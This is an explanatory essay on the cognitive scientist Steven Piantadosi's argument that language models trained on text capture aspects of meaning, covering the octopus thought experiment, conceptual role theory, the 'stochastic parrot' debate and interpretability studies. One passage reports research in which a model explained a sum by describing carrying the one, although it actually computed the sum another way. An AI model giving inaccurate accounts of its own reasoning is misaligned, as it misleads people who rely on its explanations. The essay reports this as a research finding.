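# Steven Piantadosi on whether large language models understand

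## Who Steven Piantadosi is and what the dispute is about

Steven Piantadosi is a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He argues that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already have some of what gives human words and concepts their meaning, even when trained only on text. He is a professor in Berkeley's psychology department and its Helen Wills Neuroscience Institute, and he heads the Computation and Language Lab. He has undergraduate degrees in mathematics and linguistics and a PhD from MIT in brain and cognitive sciences, according to MIAI–PRAIRIE's *LLMs and the Study of Language, Mind, and Society*, the announcement of an online seminar series. Most of his research is about people, especially how children learn language, mathematics and abstract concepts. He builds computational models of that learning, runs experiments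 with children and does anthropological fieldwork. Some of his earlier work dealt with ambiguity in language and how word lengths suit communication, as Guan, Niyogi and colleagues note in *Tackling Language Learning* (2022).

The dispute is over whether LLMs understand language. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, report a 2022 survey that asked researchers in the field whether a model trained only on text could ever, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Sceptics usually argue that predicting words teaches a model the form of language but not the meaning, because the model has no experience of the world. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) answer that objection directly in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. Piantadosi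 (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, goes further and treats the models as scientific theories of language, opposing the linguist Noam Chomsky, who explains grammar by innate principles specific to language.

### His papers, talks and interviews

- August 2022: Piantadosi and Hill released their short paper on meaning and reference (the link between a word and the thing in the world that it picks out). Felix Hill was then at the AI company DeepMind.
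- March 2023: Piantadosi posted a draft of the chapter on Chomsky to LingBuzz, an online archive for linguistics. He added a postscript on his critics that summer, and Language Science Press published *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024) on 5 July 2024.
- May 2023: he discussed the draft on SlatorPod, a language-industry podcast, in Slator's *How Large Language Models Prove Chomsky Wrong with Steven Piantadosi* (2023).
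- August 2023: he lectured on "Meaning in the Age of Large Language Models" at a workshop of Berkeley's Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. Carpenter (2023), in *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley*, urged readers to watch it. The recording is on the institute's YouTube channel, and Class Central's *Meaning in the Age of Large Language Models* gives a summary.
- September 2024: Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, reviewed the case for representing human concepts as vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers.
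- February 2025: he helped organise a five-day Simons Institute workshop and had its opening talk, "Rules vs. Neurons and what may be next", on the programme in IVADO's *LLMs, Cognitive Science, Linguistics, and Neuroscience*.
- May 2025: Josh Rule, of his lab, released a paper on whether people can learn fundamentally new concepts, which Piantadosi pinned to his profile on the social network Bluesky.
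- August 2025: Drösser (2025), in *What can LLMs tell us about human linguistics?*, interviewed him about LLMs and the theory of language.
- April 2026: MIAI–PRAIRIE scheduled him as the first speaker of its online seminar, with a preview of a forthcoming book on linking neuroscience to behaviour.

### How a language model learns

Developers first train an LLM to predict the next word, without supplying a grammar or a dictionary. The network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, to every token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word). If it gave probability $p$ to the word that did come next, its error is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a probability of 50% gives an error of 1 bit and a probability of 5% gives about 4.3. The training program uses calculus to find the direction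 to nudge each parameter so that the error falls fastest, makes the nudge, and repeats the procedure on more text. In early 2023, Piantadosi estimated that a typical model might train on hundreds of billions of tokens.

Older systems, known as n-gram models, predicted the next word from only the last few words. Current networks have an attention mechanism that lets a word far back in the text affect the prediction. Piantadosi's example is a story that ChatGPT wrote for him about ants sinking an aircraft carrier. The lead ant is named Alex, and dozens of words later the model produces "Alex" again where the sentence needs the name.

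Between reading its input and producing its output, the network computes long lists of numbers, whose pattern is its internal state. Each list is a vector, so one can treat it as a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions and ask which other points lie near it, or in what direction. Piantadosi uses the idea of hidden variables to explain why these states are useful. Someone halfway through a sentence has already worked out things that the text doesn't state, such as how the sentence is built, which sense of an ambiguous word applies, and perhaps where the story is going. A network that tracks such things will predict the next word better, so training pushes it towards internal states that do. He concedes that researchers do not deeply understand how the resulting representations work.

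Most people who use an LLM today are using one that has had further training. To get from the language model GPT-4 to the chatbot ChatGPT, as Carpenter describes it, people ranked possible answers, and their rankings went into a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons. Such a model gives each answer a reward score $r$ and assumes that

$$P(\text{a rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}.$$

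Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73%. The developers then retrain the network to produce answers that score well.

Some systems also learn from images. OpenAI's CLIP, which Piantadosi and colleagues discuss, trains on captioned pictures and learns to place each picture near its caption in a shared vector space. Researchers have since placed models that handle both pictures and words in simulated 3D environments, where rewards train the models to follow instructions. Developers now use the same general method, reinforcement learning, on tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics and programming.

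Piantadosi's best-known arguments date from 2022 and early 2023, and they defend what is probably the hardest case, a model trained only on text. The objection that such a model has no contact with the world and his answer to it do not apply unchanged to a model also trained on photographs.

### What "understand" can mean

The 2022 survey let each respondent decide what "some nontrivial sense" meant, so the even split is hard to interpret. In *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review from philosophy, psychology and computer science, Chen, Grimm and colleagues recommend stating which system is supposed to understand what. "LLMs" could refer to the whole class of networks, to one trained model, or to a model with internet access and a person prompting it. "Language" could refer to English syntax or to the meanings of words.

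They use an invented example to examine the word "understand". Two programs predict how far a falling object travels in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, ignoring air friction, and gets 76%. If understanding consists in performance, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. If it consists in what a system has inside, EQUATION has the stronger claim, because it represents how distance depends on time and a table of observations does not. Two scientists could agree on every fact about the programs and still disagree about which one understands. Some people would also require that the system acquired its knowledge through the right kind of connection to the thing understood, or that it has subjective experience.

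Real tests raise the same difficulty. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a benchmark in which a model reads a short argument and picks which of two statements is consistent with it. BERT, an early language model, scored close to human level. Then a research group noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped predict the correct answer, and when researchers altered the data to remove those cues, BERT's score fell to roughly chance. Its high score was therefore weak evidence about what it had learned. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look inside the network instead, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They distinguish a hierarchy of three varieties of understanding. They think that studies of LLMs' inner workings increasingly undermine the view that the models merely imitate, but only when combined with a theory of what understanding is.

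Piantadosi writes mostly about meaning. He and Hill dispute the claim that LLMs are necessarily incapable of acquiring it. They argue that a concept's meaning comes from its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts. They claim only that LLM meanings may resemble human ones in many ways, but not all.

Piantadosi and Hill also discuss intention, which they treat as separate from meaning, and distinguish two kinds. In the first, a speaker's words come from an internal representation of what those words mean, and they think LLMs have this kind of intention. In the second, a speaker intends to achieve something by speaking, which takes planning. They are more tentative about this kind, judging it "probable" that LLMs plan in some implicit way, less explicitly and less well than people.

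Piantadosi has been much more critical of the models' reasoning. In his chapter on Chomsky, he describes them as strong on syntax and on aspects of meaning but easy to trip up with logical problems, and in the Slator interview he said that they lack certain human modes of reasoning. Those remarks concern the systems of early 2023, and later models reason far better. In their 2024 review, Piantadosi and colleagues list analogy among the things that even advanced models struggle with, but they also cite a study in which a version of GPT-3 matched or beat human participants on every analogy task it was given. His argument about meaning does not depend on how well the models reason, since a system could have meaningful words and still reason badly with them.

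Piantadosi gives a partial answer to whether LLMs work as people do. He thinks they capture something real about how human concepts and grammar are organised, but he accepts that they learn from far more text than any child gets and that it is unclear how well they match actual brains.

None of the three papers uses consciousness in its argument. Piantadosi and Hill describe some models as "aware" of how likely they are to answer a question correctly, but this refers to estimating their own accuracy, which doesn't require experience. Chen and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness. Someone who thinks it does could accept everything Piantadosi says about meaning and still deny that an LLM understands.

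Piantadosi never defines "understanding" in these papers. His paper with Hill uses the word in passing, first in quotation marks for something critics say LLMs will never achieve, and later in a remark that agency and human-like perception may lead to the richest understanding of language in machines. In the chapter, he lists "understanding" the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" among the things current models get right, which is a claim about performance. His considered position on meaning, shared with Hill, is that one has to examine how a system's internal states relate to one another, because nobody can read off its meanings from its architecture or training data. In the vocabulary of *Machine understanding*, their account of meaning is about what the system has inside rather than how it performs, with no separate condition about its history.

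Other writers have not always distinguished meaning from understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer quote Piantadosi and Hill's claim that LLMs "likely capture important aspects of meaning" as an example of the view that LLMs have understanding and general reasoning. The quotation is accurate, but the claim is narrower than that view. Mitchell and Krakauer tie human understanding to causal mental models, which people use to predict, to explain and to test hypotheses by acting on the world. An LLM could meet Piantadosi and Hill's standard for meaning and still fall well short of this kind of understanding.

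## The octopus argument and whether text alone can give words meaning

Piantadosi and Hill wrote their 2022 paper largely in answer to a thought experiment by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In it, two English speakers on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an undersea cable, which a very intelligent octopus taps. The octopus has never been on land and knows no English, but over time it works out which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. It may keep up the small talk well, but it could not say which of several objects was a coconut, because everything it knows about the word concerns other words. Bender and Koller conclude that an LLM trained only on text is in the same position, and that no amount of skill at prediction will give it meanings.

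They also expected the octopus to be found out when a message called for knowledge of real objects, such as a question about how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that current LLMs often answer such questions plausibly, so they retell the story with an octopus that the islanders might never detect. Good answers alone can't refute the remaining claim, which is about meaning.

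### Why reference does not fix meaning

Piantadosi and Hill reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. Many meaningful terms have no clear referent. Nobody can point at "justice" or "wit", and a "perpetual motion machine" can't exist. San Francisco has no king, yet people can reason that if it had one, he'd live in the Presidio. Two expressions can also share a referent and still differ in meaning. In an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, "morning star" and "evening star" both name Venus, but people once took them for two different things.

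Even concrete words are hard to explain by what they refer to. Everyone can picture a postage stamp, but stamps could be made of clear glass, be too small to see, or exist only as an online record, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the term has considered all these possible referents, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the referents can't determine the concept. Very roughly, people call something a postage stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. When credit cards arrived as a new form of payment, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with one.

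These examples show that meaning involves more than reference, but they don't show that "coconut" would mean the same to someone who had never perceived one, and Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that it would. They also argue against a slightly narrower view than Bender and Koller's, which defines meaning as a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate. Arguing against reference doesn't address the part about intention, which later critics have built on.

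The positive half of their reply explains meaning as conceptual role, a view philosophers call conceptual role theory. They borrow the philosopher Ned Block's example of the equation $f = ma$, which states how force, mass and acceleration relate but doesn't quite define them. Most people have only a vague idea of what force and mass ultimately are (something about particles or the Higgs field), but their thoughts about the equation are still meaningful. Categories can depend on background theories in the same way. "Prime numbers or apples" sounds like an incoherent category until you learn that these are the things to talk about with Wilma, a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm.

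This is why Piantadosi and Hill look for meaning in how a model's internal states relate to each other, rather than in its architecture, data or training objective. In their view, the fact that a model learned by predicting words doesn't prove that its words are meaningless. Once a model treats it as probable that people put stamps on letters so they can be delivered, they say, it has acquired some of the conceptual role of "stamp".

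### How rules of combination create a role

Piantadosi explains how a role can give meaning to something that has none by itself with an idea from mathematical logic, Church encoding. It means making the parts of one system interact so that they reproduce the behaviour of another. Piantadosi and colleagues use fractions as their illustration. Most computer processors have no built-in fractions, but a programmer can store $a/b$ as the pair $(a,b)$ and lay down two rules:

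$$(a,b)+(c,d)=(ad+cb,\;bd) \qquad (a,b)\times(c,d)=(ac,\;bd)$$

Then $(1,2)+(1,3)=(1\cdot 3+1\cdot 2,\;2\cdot 3)=(5,6)$, which is correct, since $\tfrac12+\tfrac13=\tfrac56$. Only the rules make the first number a numerator.

The multiplication rule alone would not settle this, because it treats both places alike, and someone who read every pair upside down would still get correct products. The addition rule excludes that reading, since the sum above would become $2+3=\tfrac65$, which is false. The more relations a system has to satisfy, the fewer ways there are to interpret its parts.

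Piantadosi and Hill propose that neural networks learn in a comparable way. Training would adjust the parameters until the network's internal states interact as the concepts of some domain do. A state would come to mean AND, for example, by combining properly with states for TRUE and FALSE. They cite earlier work by Piantadosi showing that a learner of this kind could acquire logic, lists, numbers and recursion without starting with them. That work shows that such learning is possible in principle, but doesn't establish whether predicting text produces it.

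### What text can reveal

Piantadosi and Hill treat that question as empirical and think the answer so far is a partial yes. Text contains clues to people's conceptual roles because those roles produced the text. They compare this to inferring a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produces them.

They also appeal to embedding theorems, results about how much of a system one can reconstruct from a thin record of it. A single reading of a pendulum's position doesn't tell you which way it is swinging, but two readings a moment apart do. More generally, suppose that the full state of a system needs $d$ numbers to describe it and an instrument records just one number, $y(t)$. Take $m$ readings at intervals of $\tau$ and treat them as one point:

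$$\big(y(t),\;y(t-\tau),\;\dots,\;y(t-(m-1)\tau)\big)$$

Floris Takens proved in 1981 that, under fairly general conditions, these points trace a faithful copy of the shape that the system's own states trace if $m$ is at least $2d+1$. So a one-dimensional record can preserve a many-dimensional geometry.

Piantadosi and Hill suggest that text is a low-dimensional record of how people use concepts, from which a learner might recover some properties of the concepts. They are drawing an analogy to Takens's theorem, which covers deterministic systems recorded without noise, and the writing of millions of people doesn't meet those conditions. They insist on a weaker conclusion, that there may be no simple way to intuit what a learner can or can't work out from text. That seems right, and it is enough to undercut the octopus story, which depends on this kind of intuition.

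Their other piece of evidence is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It was trained only on single proteins, without zinc ions, yet it often correctly places the parts of a protein around the spot where a zinc ion belongs. It can also often infer how many copies of a protein must come together before the protein folds. AlphaFold learned from protein data, so this is little direct evidence about language, but it shows that a network of a related design can infer things that its training data left out.

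### Colour words in models that have never seen colour

Colour is a good test case because researchers know the structure that a text-trained model would have to match. When the psychologist Roger Shepard arranged colours so that the distances between them fitted people's ratings of how similar they look, the colours formed the familiar colour wheel.

Abdou and colleagues, in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), looked for a similar structure in the vectors that text-trained models compute for colour words. They compared the layout of those vectors with a standard colour space, in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people. The correspondence was statistically significant, and it was closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

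Patel and Pavlick, in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), asked whether a few examples could connect such a structure to the world. Their prompts paired some colour words with the amounts of red, green and blue that make up each colour, and the model had to supply the amounts for other words. They ran a similar test with directions, teaching a model "left" in a small grid drawn in text and then asking about "right". Smaller models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, generalised to several concepts missing from the examples. So if the octopus's knowledge has the right structure, showing it a few labelled objects might help it considerably in finding the coconut. However, the colours and grids were written as text, so neither test involved seeing anything.

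More recent evidence, reviewed by Søgaard (2025) in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, extends the comparison well beyond colour. It suggests that text-trained models of different designs and in different languages arrive at similar geometries, which also resemble those of models trained on images. The resemblance is often close enough for a linear mapping to carry word vectors onto image vectors. Søgaard takes this as support for "weak" reference, meaning reference to some representation of the world rather than the world itself. He assigns Piantadosi and Hill a more cautious position, that LLMs learn relations between expressions but not reference. This somewhat understates their view, since they write that having the right relations allows you to determine the reference.

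### What Piantadosi and Hill concede, and what images add

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as "just one (optional) aspect of a word's full conceptual role", important for some concepts and irrelevant to others, much as colour is. They accept that text-only models lack parts of the conceptual role that many words have for humans, such as what a coconut looks like, and that perceiving and acting in a world like ours would enrich a model's meanings.

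They deny that there is a threshold below which meaning is absent. "Water" meant something before anyone knew its chemical composition, and discovering that water is H₂O added connections to a concept people already had. Likewise, they see no reason to say that a system with only one kind of input has a meaningless world just because more senses would enrich it. In their view, a model that also takes images has richer concepts than a text-only one, and they cite studies in which such models matched human judgements better.

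CLIP, a model that learns to match photographs with captions, can pick a picture of a coconut out of a set, so not every model that handles words fails as the octopus does. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this settles the philosophical problem, because CLIP links word vectors to picture vectors, which are also representations, and its training rewards only correct matching. They conclude that images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for connecting a model's states to the world, though either can help.

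### Can relations between words ever reach the world?

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the underlying worry with a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who knew no Chinese could look up word after word and find only more unknown words. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that LLMs face the same problem with vectors. They distinguish five things that people call grounding: links from a representation to the world, to sensory representations, to other words, to a conversation partner's interpretation, and to a store of facts. In their view, only a link to the world solves the problem. Conceptual role supplies links to other words, which might be enough for "and" or "or" but not for most of the vocabulary.

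Piantadosi and Hill can answer that most of the vocabulary doesn't depend on such links as heavily as this assumes, which is the point of the postage stamp example. The answer is less persuasive for "coconut" or "gold". But Coelho Mollo and Millière also disagree with Bender and Koller, because they think LLMs can get the missing link. The people who wrote the training text were in contact with the world, so the text carries information about it, just as most people know about enriched uranium only from others. A model's states must also have the function of carrying that information, so that they can be wrong about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that further training that rewards factual accuracy supplies this function, and that next-word prediction alone may do so in limited domains. They claim only that the states are meaningful, and leave open whether the model understands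 anything.

Søgaard objects that, on this view, two models with identical parameters could differ in whether their words refer, just because one had gone through the extra training. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this consequence because they hold that history is part of what makes a state a representation. Piantadosi and Hill's account avoids it, since identical models have identical conceptual roles.

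### Missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a speaker's intention fixes what an ambiguous word means. In their example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her listeners would naturally take her to mean the sports equipment, yet most people would judge what she said false, because she meant the animal. They argue that an LLM has no such intention and that nothing else settles what its words mean. On their view, people find meaning in its output as they might in an ant's trail that happens to form a sentence.

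They don't require a conscious intention, only an internal concept of one kind of bat that explains why the speaker produced the word. They deny that LLMs have even this, partly because a model assigns "bat" the same vector whichever kind is meant. That is true only of the first step of processing. Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that each layer then revises a word's vector in light of the words around it. By the later layers, "bat" can have quite different vectors in a cricket report and a text about caves. Researchers can investigate whether those vectors play the role of Sita's concept by looking inside the model, the approach Piantadosi and Hill recommend. Piantadosi and Hill think LLMs do have intentions in roughly this sense.

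Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other argument is harder to answer. They grant, for the sake of argument, that conceptual role gives the meaning of "and", and that an LLM follows the rules for it by inferring "A and B" from A and B, and each part from "A and B". But an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages without meaning anything by it. The pattern expresses conjunction only if A and B already stand for things that can be true or false.

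A defender can say that one switch has almost no structure, while an LLM's "and" connects to thousands of other words that constrain how to read it, as the addition rule constrained the pairs. But the rules for pairs fix which number is the numerator, not whether the fractions measure cake or money. Extra structure rules out many readings, but it isn't obvious that it could rule out every reading with the wrong subject matter.

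### Names, old and new

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that names refer through chains of use that lead back to their bearers. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch applies this to LLMs. He imagines Martha, who has never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Her only belief about him is false and she couldn't pick him out of a crowd, but she is still talking about Obama when she repeats the claim. Koch concludes that the octopus example is a poor test of reference, because people would fail it for many of the names they use.

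Kripke required that a person picking up a name intend to use it as others do. Koch, who assumes that LLMs have no intentions, argues that this requirement exists to keep later uses continuous with earlier ones, and that training achieves the same continuity by making an LLM use words as its training text does. He defends this for proper names and a wider class of terms, but only as a claim about what the words refer to, leaving aside whether the model itself refers to anything. If he is right, the words a text-trained model produces do refer, and Bender and Koller are wrong for a quite different reason from the one Piantadosi and Hill give. Søgaard worries that the standard is too easy to meet, since a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would be causally connected to its training text in the same way.

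Inheritance also can't explain names that a model makes up. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that LLM text borrows its meaning from human text, as a photocopy does from its original, but they also raise a problem for it. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for the person and state some facts. GPT-4 wrote that "Marion Starlight" played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though nobody in the training data had used it for him. A model could likewise draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts.

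Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest solution may be to credit LLMs with beliefs and intentions, if one thinks a system has these whenever they explain its behaviour well. Conceptual role theory offers another solution, in which the description surrounding "Marion Starlight" gives the name a role that picks out Robespierre. Martha's case shows that not every name can work this way, since her one belief about Obama is false. But descriptions could fix what new names refer to, and chains of use could do the same for old ones. Koch himself allows that an LLM could introduce a name by description.

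### Older objections to conceptual role theory

Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person here and their double there would have had the same thoughts about "water", with the same conceptual role, but one would have been referring to H₂O and the other to XYZ. So conceptual role within the head doesn't fix reference. The common response, which Block favoured, is that meaning has two parts, one internal and one that depends on the surroundings. Piantadosi and Hill can readily accept this, since they claim only that LLMs share important aspects of meaning. But it implies that an LLM's conceptual roles, however good, would not by themselves give its words all the meaning that human words have.

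Millière and Buckner also point out that Block's original theory included sensory input and behaviour as well as reasoning, and a text-only model has neither sensory input nor behaviour in any straightforward sense. This objection is weaker for models that process images or control robots. Their more serious doubt is whether correlations learned from predicting text amount to the inferential roles that the theory needs or merely simulate them. Inferences can be correct or incorrect, whereas these correlations only reflect how often one word follows another. The colour studies don't resolve this doubt, because a model could represent the relations between colour words accurately and still reason badly about colour. Better evidence would come from changing a model's internal state and checking whether its conclusions change as the concept's role predicts.

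The last standard objection is holism. If every relation counts towards a concept's meaning, then learning one new fact about coconuts changes what "coconut" means, and no two people ever share a concept. Piantadosi and Hill speak of similarity instead of identity, so two people, or a person and an LLM, can have concepts that match to a degree. Critics reply that similarity has to be measured against something shared, and two systems have nothing shared to compare if all their concepts differ.

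The work on geometry suggests an answer. Piantadosi and Hill cite researchers who aligned the word vectors of two languages well enough to translate between them, without giving the system any matching pairs of words. The pattern of relations among the words was enough to find the matches. So we can compare two systems of concepts without first assuming that they share any, though Piantadosi and Hill don't say how close the match must be before an LLM and a person count as meaning the same thing.

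## Why he rejects "stochastic parrot" and "autocomplete"

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. They use it for a system "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data according to probabilities ("stochastic" means governed by chance), without reference to meaning.

Bender and her co-authors start from how people communicate. A speaker wants to convey something and keeps track of what the listener knows. A reader forms a rough picture of the writer, even a stranger, and uses it to work out what the writer meant. People do this automatically with machine text too, so they find it coherent although, on this view, nobody meant anything by it. They think an LLM can't have communicative intent or a model of its reader's mind, because its training data never included sharing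 thoughts with a listener.

Much of the paper is about the harm done when people mistake such text for the words of someone accountable. In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation system turned his Facebook post, "good morning", into "attack them". Bender told Tech Brew in 2021 that the metaphor was about "not being fooled" by a computer that reproduces patterns. That advice is reasonable whatever goes on inside a model, and Piantadosi's objections don't refute it.

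"Autocomplete" is an older and vaguer label than "stochastic parrot". Piantadosi cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who used it in a June 2022 blog post, *Nonsense on Stilts*. A Google engineer had claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and Marcus replied that it only tries to be "the best version of autocomplete it can be". He compared such systems to Scrabble players who score points with words from a language they don't speak. He added that a car's navigation system does connect its data to the world. Piantadosi reports Marcus as saying that the models are just the same as the autocomplete on your phone, which is a cruder claim than the post makes. Marcus mostly objected that the systems lack a connection to the world, so his argument overlaps with the octopus argument. In *New adventures in AI hype* (2025), he wrote that the essence of his argument applied equally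 to the newer models, though that argument was about sentience.

### Internal states and intentions

In 2022, Piantadosi and Hill answered both descriptions by arguing that the key difference between LLMs and "autocompleting parrots" is that LLMs have "rich, causal, and structured internal states". Any program, including a phone keyboard, passes through some state before it produces output, so the argument depends on the states being "rich" and "structured". They cite work in which a model's states tracked objects and situations as a text went on. If such states have conceptual roles, the words they cause express something the model represents, and Piantadosi and Hill call this semantic intent. Readers who reject their account of meaning can also reject this step.

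Piantadosi and Hill also object that Bender and her co-authors infer what a model lacks from what its training data lacked. On Piantadosi and Hill's account of meaning, you have to look inside the model to find out what it lacks.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic have since studied the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They trained a more readable network to imitate part of the model's computation. This network uses 30 million "features", many of which become active for a recognisable concept. They traced how these features influenced one another, then changed the corresponding activity in the original model to see whether its output changed as predicted.

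When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", partly through features for Texas. When the researchers replaced those with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". This is fairly direct evidence that the model has structured states that affect its output, since changing one concept changed the answer as that concept's role predicts. The model also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route through Texas.

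In another result from the same study, the model's explanation of a sum was something like parroting, though its calculation was not. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. But when asked how it got 95, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The researchers think it learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, and learned separately how to do them.

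The evidence on whether models represent what other people think is mixed. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review tests of false belief, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away and the model must say where the owner will look. Kosinski had an assistant write forty new tests to rule out memorised answers, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Ullman then made small changes that removed the false belief. In one, a bag labelled "chocolate" was transparent, so the person could see it held popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often failed to adjust its answer. Pi and colleagues found that stating such consequences explicitly (a transparent bag lets you see the popcorn) fixed many of the errors. This suggests the weakness was often in knowledge of the physical world rather than in representing beliefs. Even these old models' results are hard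 to reconcile with the claim that no LLM could have any model of another mind.

Bender has answered the retort that people are stochastic parrots too. She told WHYY, in *Artificial voices sound like us*, that people do reuse phrases they have heard, but they do so because the phrases mean something to them, and with the intent to communicate. In a later lecture, which The Student Life reported in *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when an LLM's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one to consulting a Magic 8 Ball. The claim about chance is false if taken literally, since LLMs answer far more questions correctly than a random guesser would. She may have meant that nothing in the system aims at truth, which is a more serious claim, but Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about training that rewards factual accuracy counts against it.

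### The ant, the aircraft carrier and Donald Trump

In his chapter on Chomsky, Piantadosi instead argues that the models produce coherent text that isn't in their training data. In early 2023 he gave ChatGPT odd requests that nobody was likely to have written about, and printed the first response to each.

One request produced the story about ants sinking an aircraft carrier. In it, telepathic ants weave a ship out of twigs, arm it with miniature torpedoes and hit the carrier's weak spots. The story ends with a note that real ants could not do this. Piantadosi searched Google for the opening, about a colony of ants in a far-off land, and found no match.

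The search makes it unlikely that ChatGPT copied that sentence from a public web page, but it doesn't show much more. Google doesn't index everything a model may have trained on, and an exact search misses the same story told in other words. New sentences are also easy to produce. If a writer has three sensible choices at each of 14 places in a sentence, there are $3^{14}$, or about 4.8 million, possible sentences, most of which will never have appeared anywhere. Even an n-gram model, which looks only at the last few words, constantly produces sequences that nobody has written.

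Piantadosi points out that a model that only repeated what it had seen could never generate anything new. That is true, but Bender and her co-authors never said that models only repeat. They described a system that stitches fragments together, and they would expect it to produce new combinations. His point about coherence is stronger. In the story, the ants study the carrier's weak spots, and in the next sentence their torpedoes hit those spots. Bender and her co-authors had already granted that LLM text can seem coherent over whole paragraphs, but they attributed the coherence to the reader. They may be right about what the story means, but the link between the weak spots and the torpedoes is in the text, whoever reads it, and something in the model has to produce it.

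Piantadosi also asked ChatGPT to state the fundamental theorem of arithmetic in the style of Donald Trump. According to this theorem, every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way (12 is 2 × 2 × 3, for instance). ChatGPT stated it correctly, called it "tremendous" and added, "Believe me, I know a lot about prime numbers". Piantadosi argues that the training text contained the theorem and Trump's way of talking, but not the two together. He supports this with a joke, that there is "no possibility" Trump understands prime numbers, and reports no search for parodies. Still, this example is more telling than the one about ants. Splicing a textbook passage to a Trump speech would not give this result, because the model had to keep the content of one and the style of the other throughout.

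In another test he asked about "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", Chomsky's example of a sentence that is grammatical but meaningless. ChatGPT explained why the sentence is interesting, and Piantadosi conceded that it was "surely mostly" regurgitating. He then asked for ten similar sentences and got lines such as "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly". Marcus and the linguist Daniel Milway objected that many word pairs still made sense. Piantadosi replied that all ten had the grammatical form of the original, so the model could separate form from meaning, and that the critics hadn't checked whether people would do any better.

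Piantadosi accepts that the models learn by predicting text and says that they certainly memorise some constructions. He wrote that talking to one was like talking to a child "who happened to have memorized much of the internet". But he denies that these facts settle what the models have learned. In the Slator interview he explained that repeated next-word prediction can lead a model to discover things about language, and potentially about the world. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar point by comparing training to evolution, a simple process that has produced very intricate organisms.

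### Do models plan what they will say?

Piantadosi and Hill's other claim about intention was that LLMs probably plan implicitly. In 2022 this conjecture had little direct evidence. Rhyming verse can be used to test it, because the earlier words in a line have to lead up to the rhyme at the end. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes planning, where a model settles on the rhyme in advance and chooses the other words to reach it, from improvising, where it picks each word as it comes and looks for a rhyme only at the end.

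Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they had set out to show that the model didn't plan. But features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. These changes worked only at the line break. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable in the middle of the line, so the planned ending influenced the words before it.

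The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. One sample they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". The feature may therefore stand for the animal as much as for the word, but this also makes the success rate a little harder to interpret.

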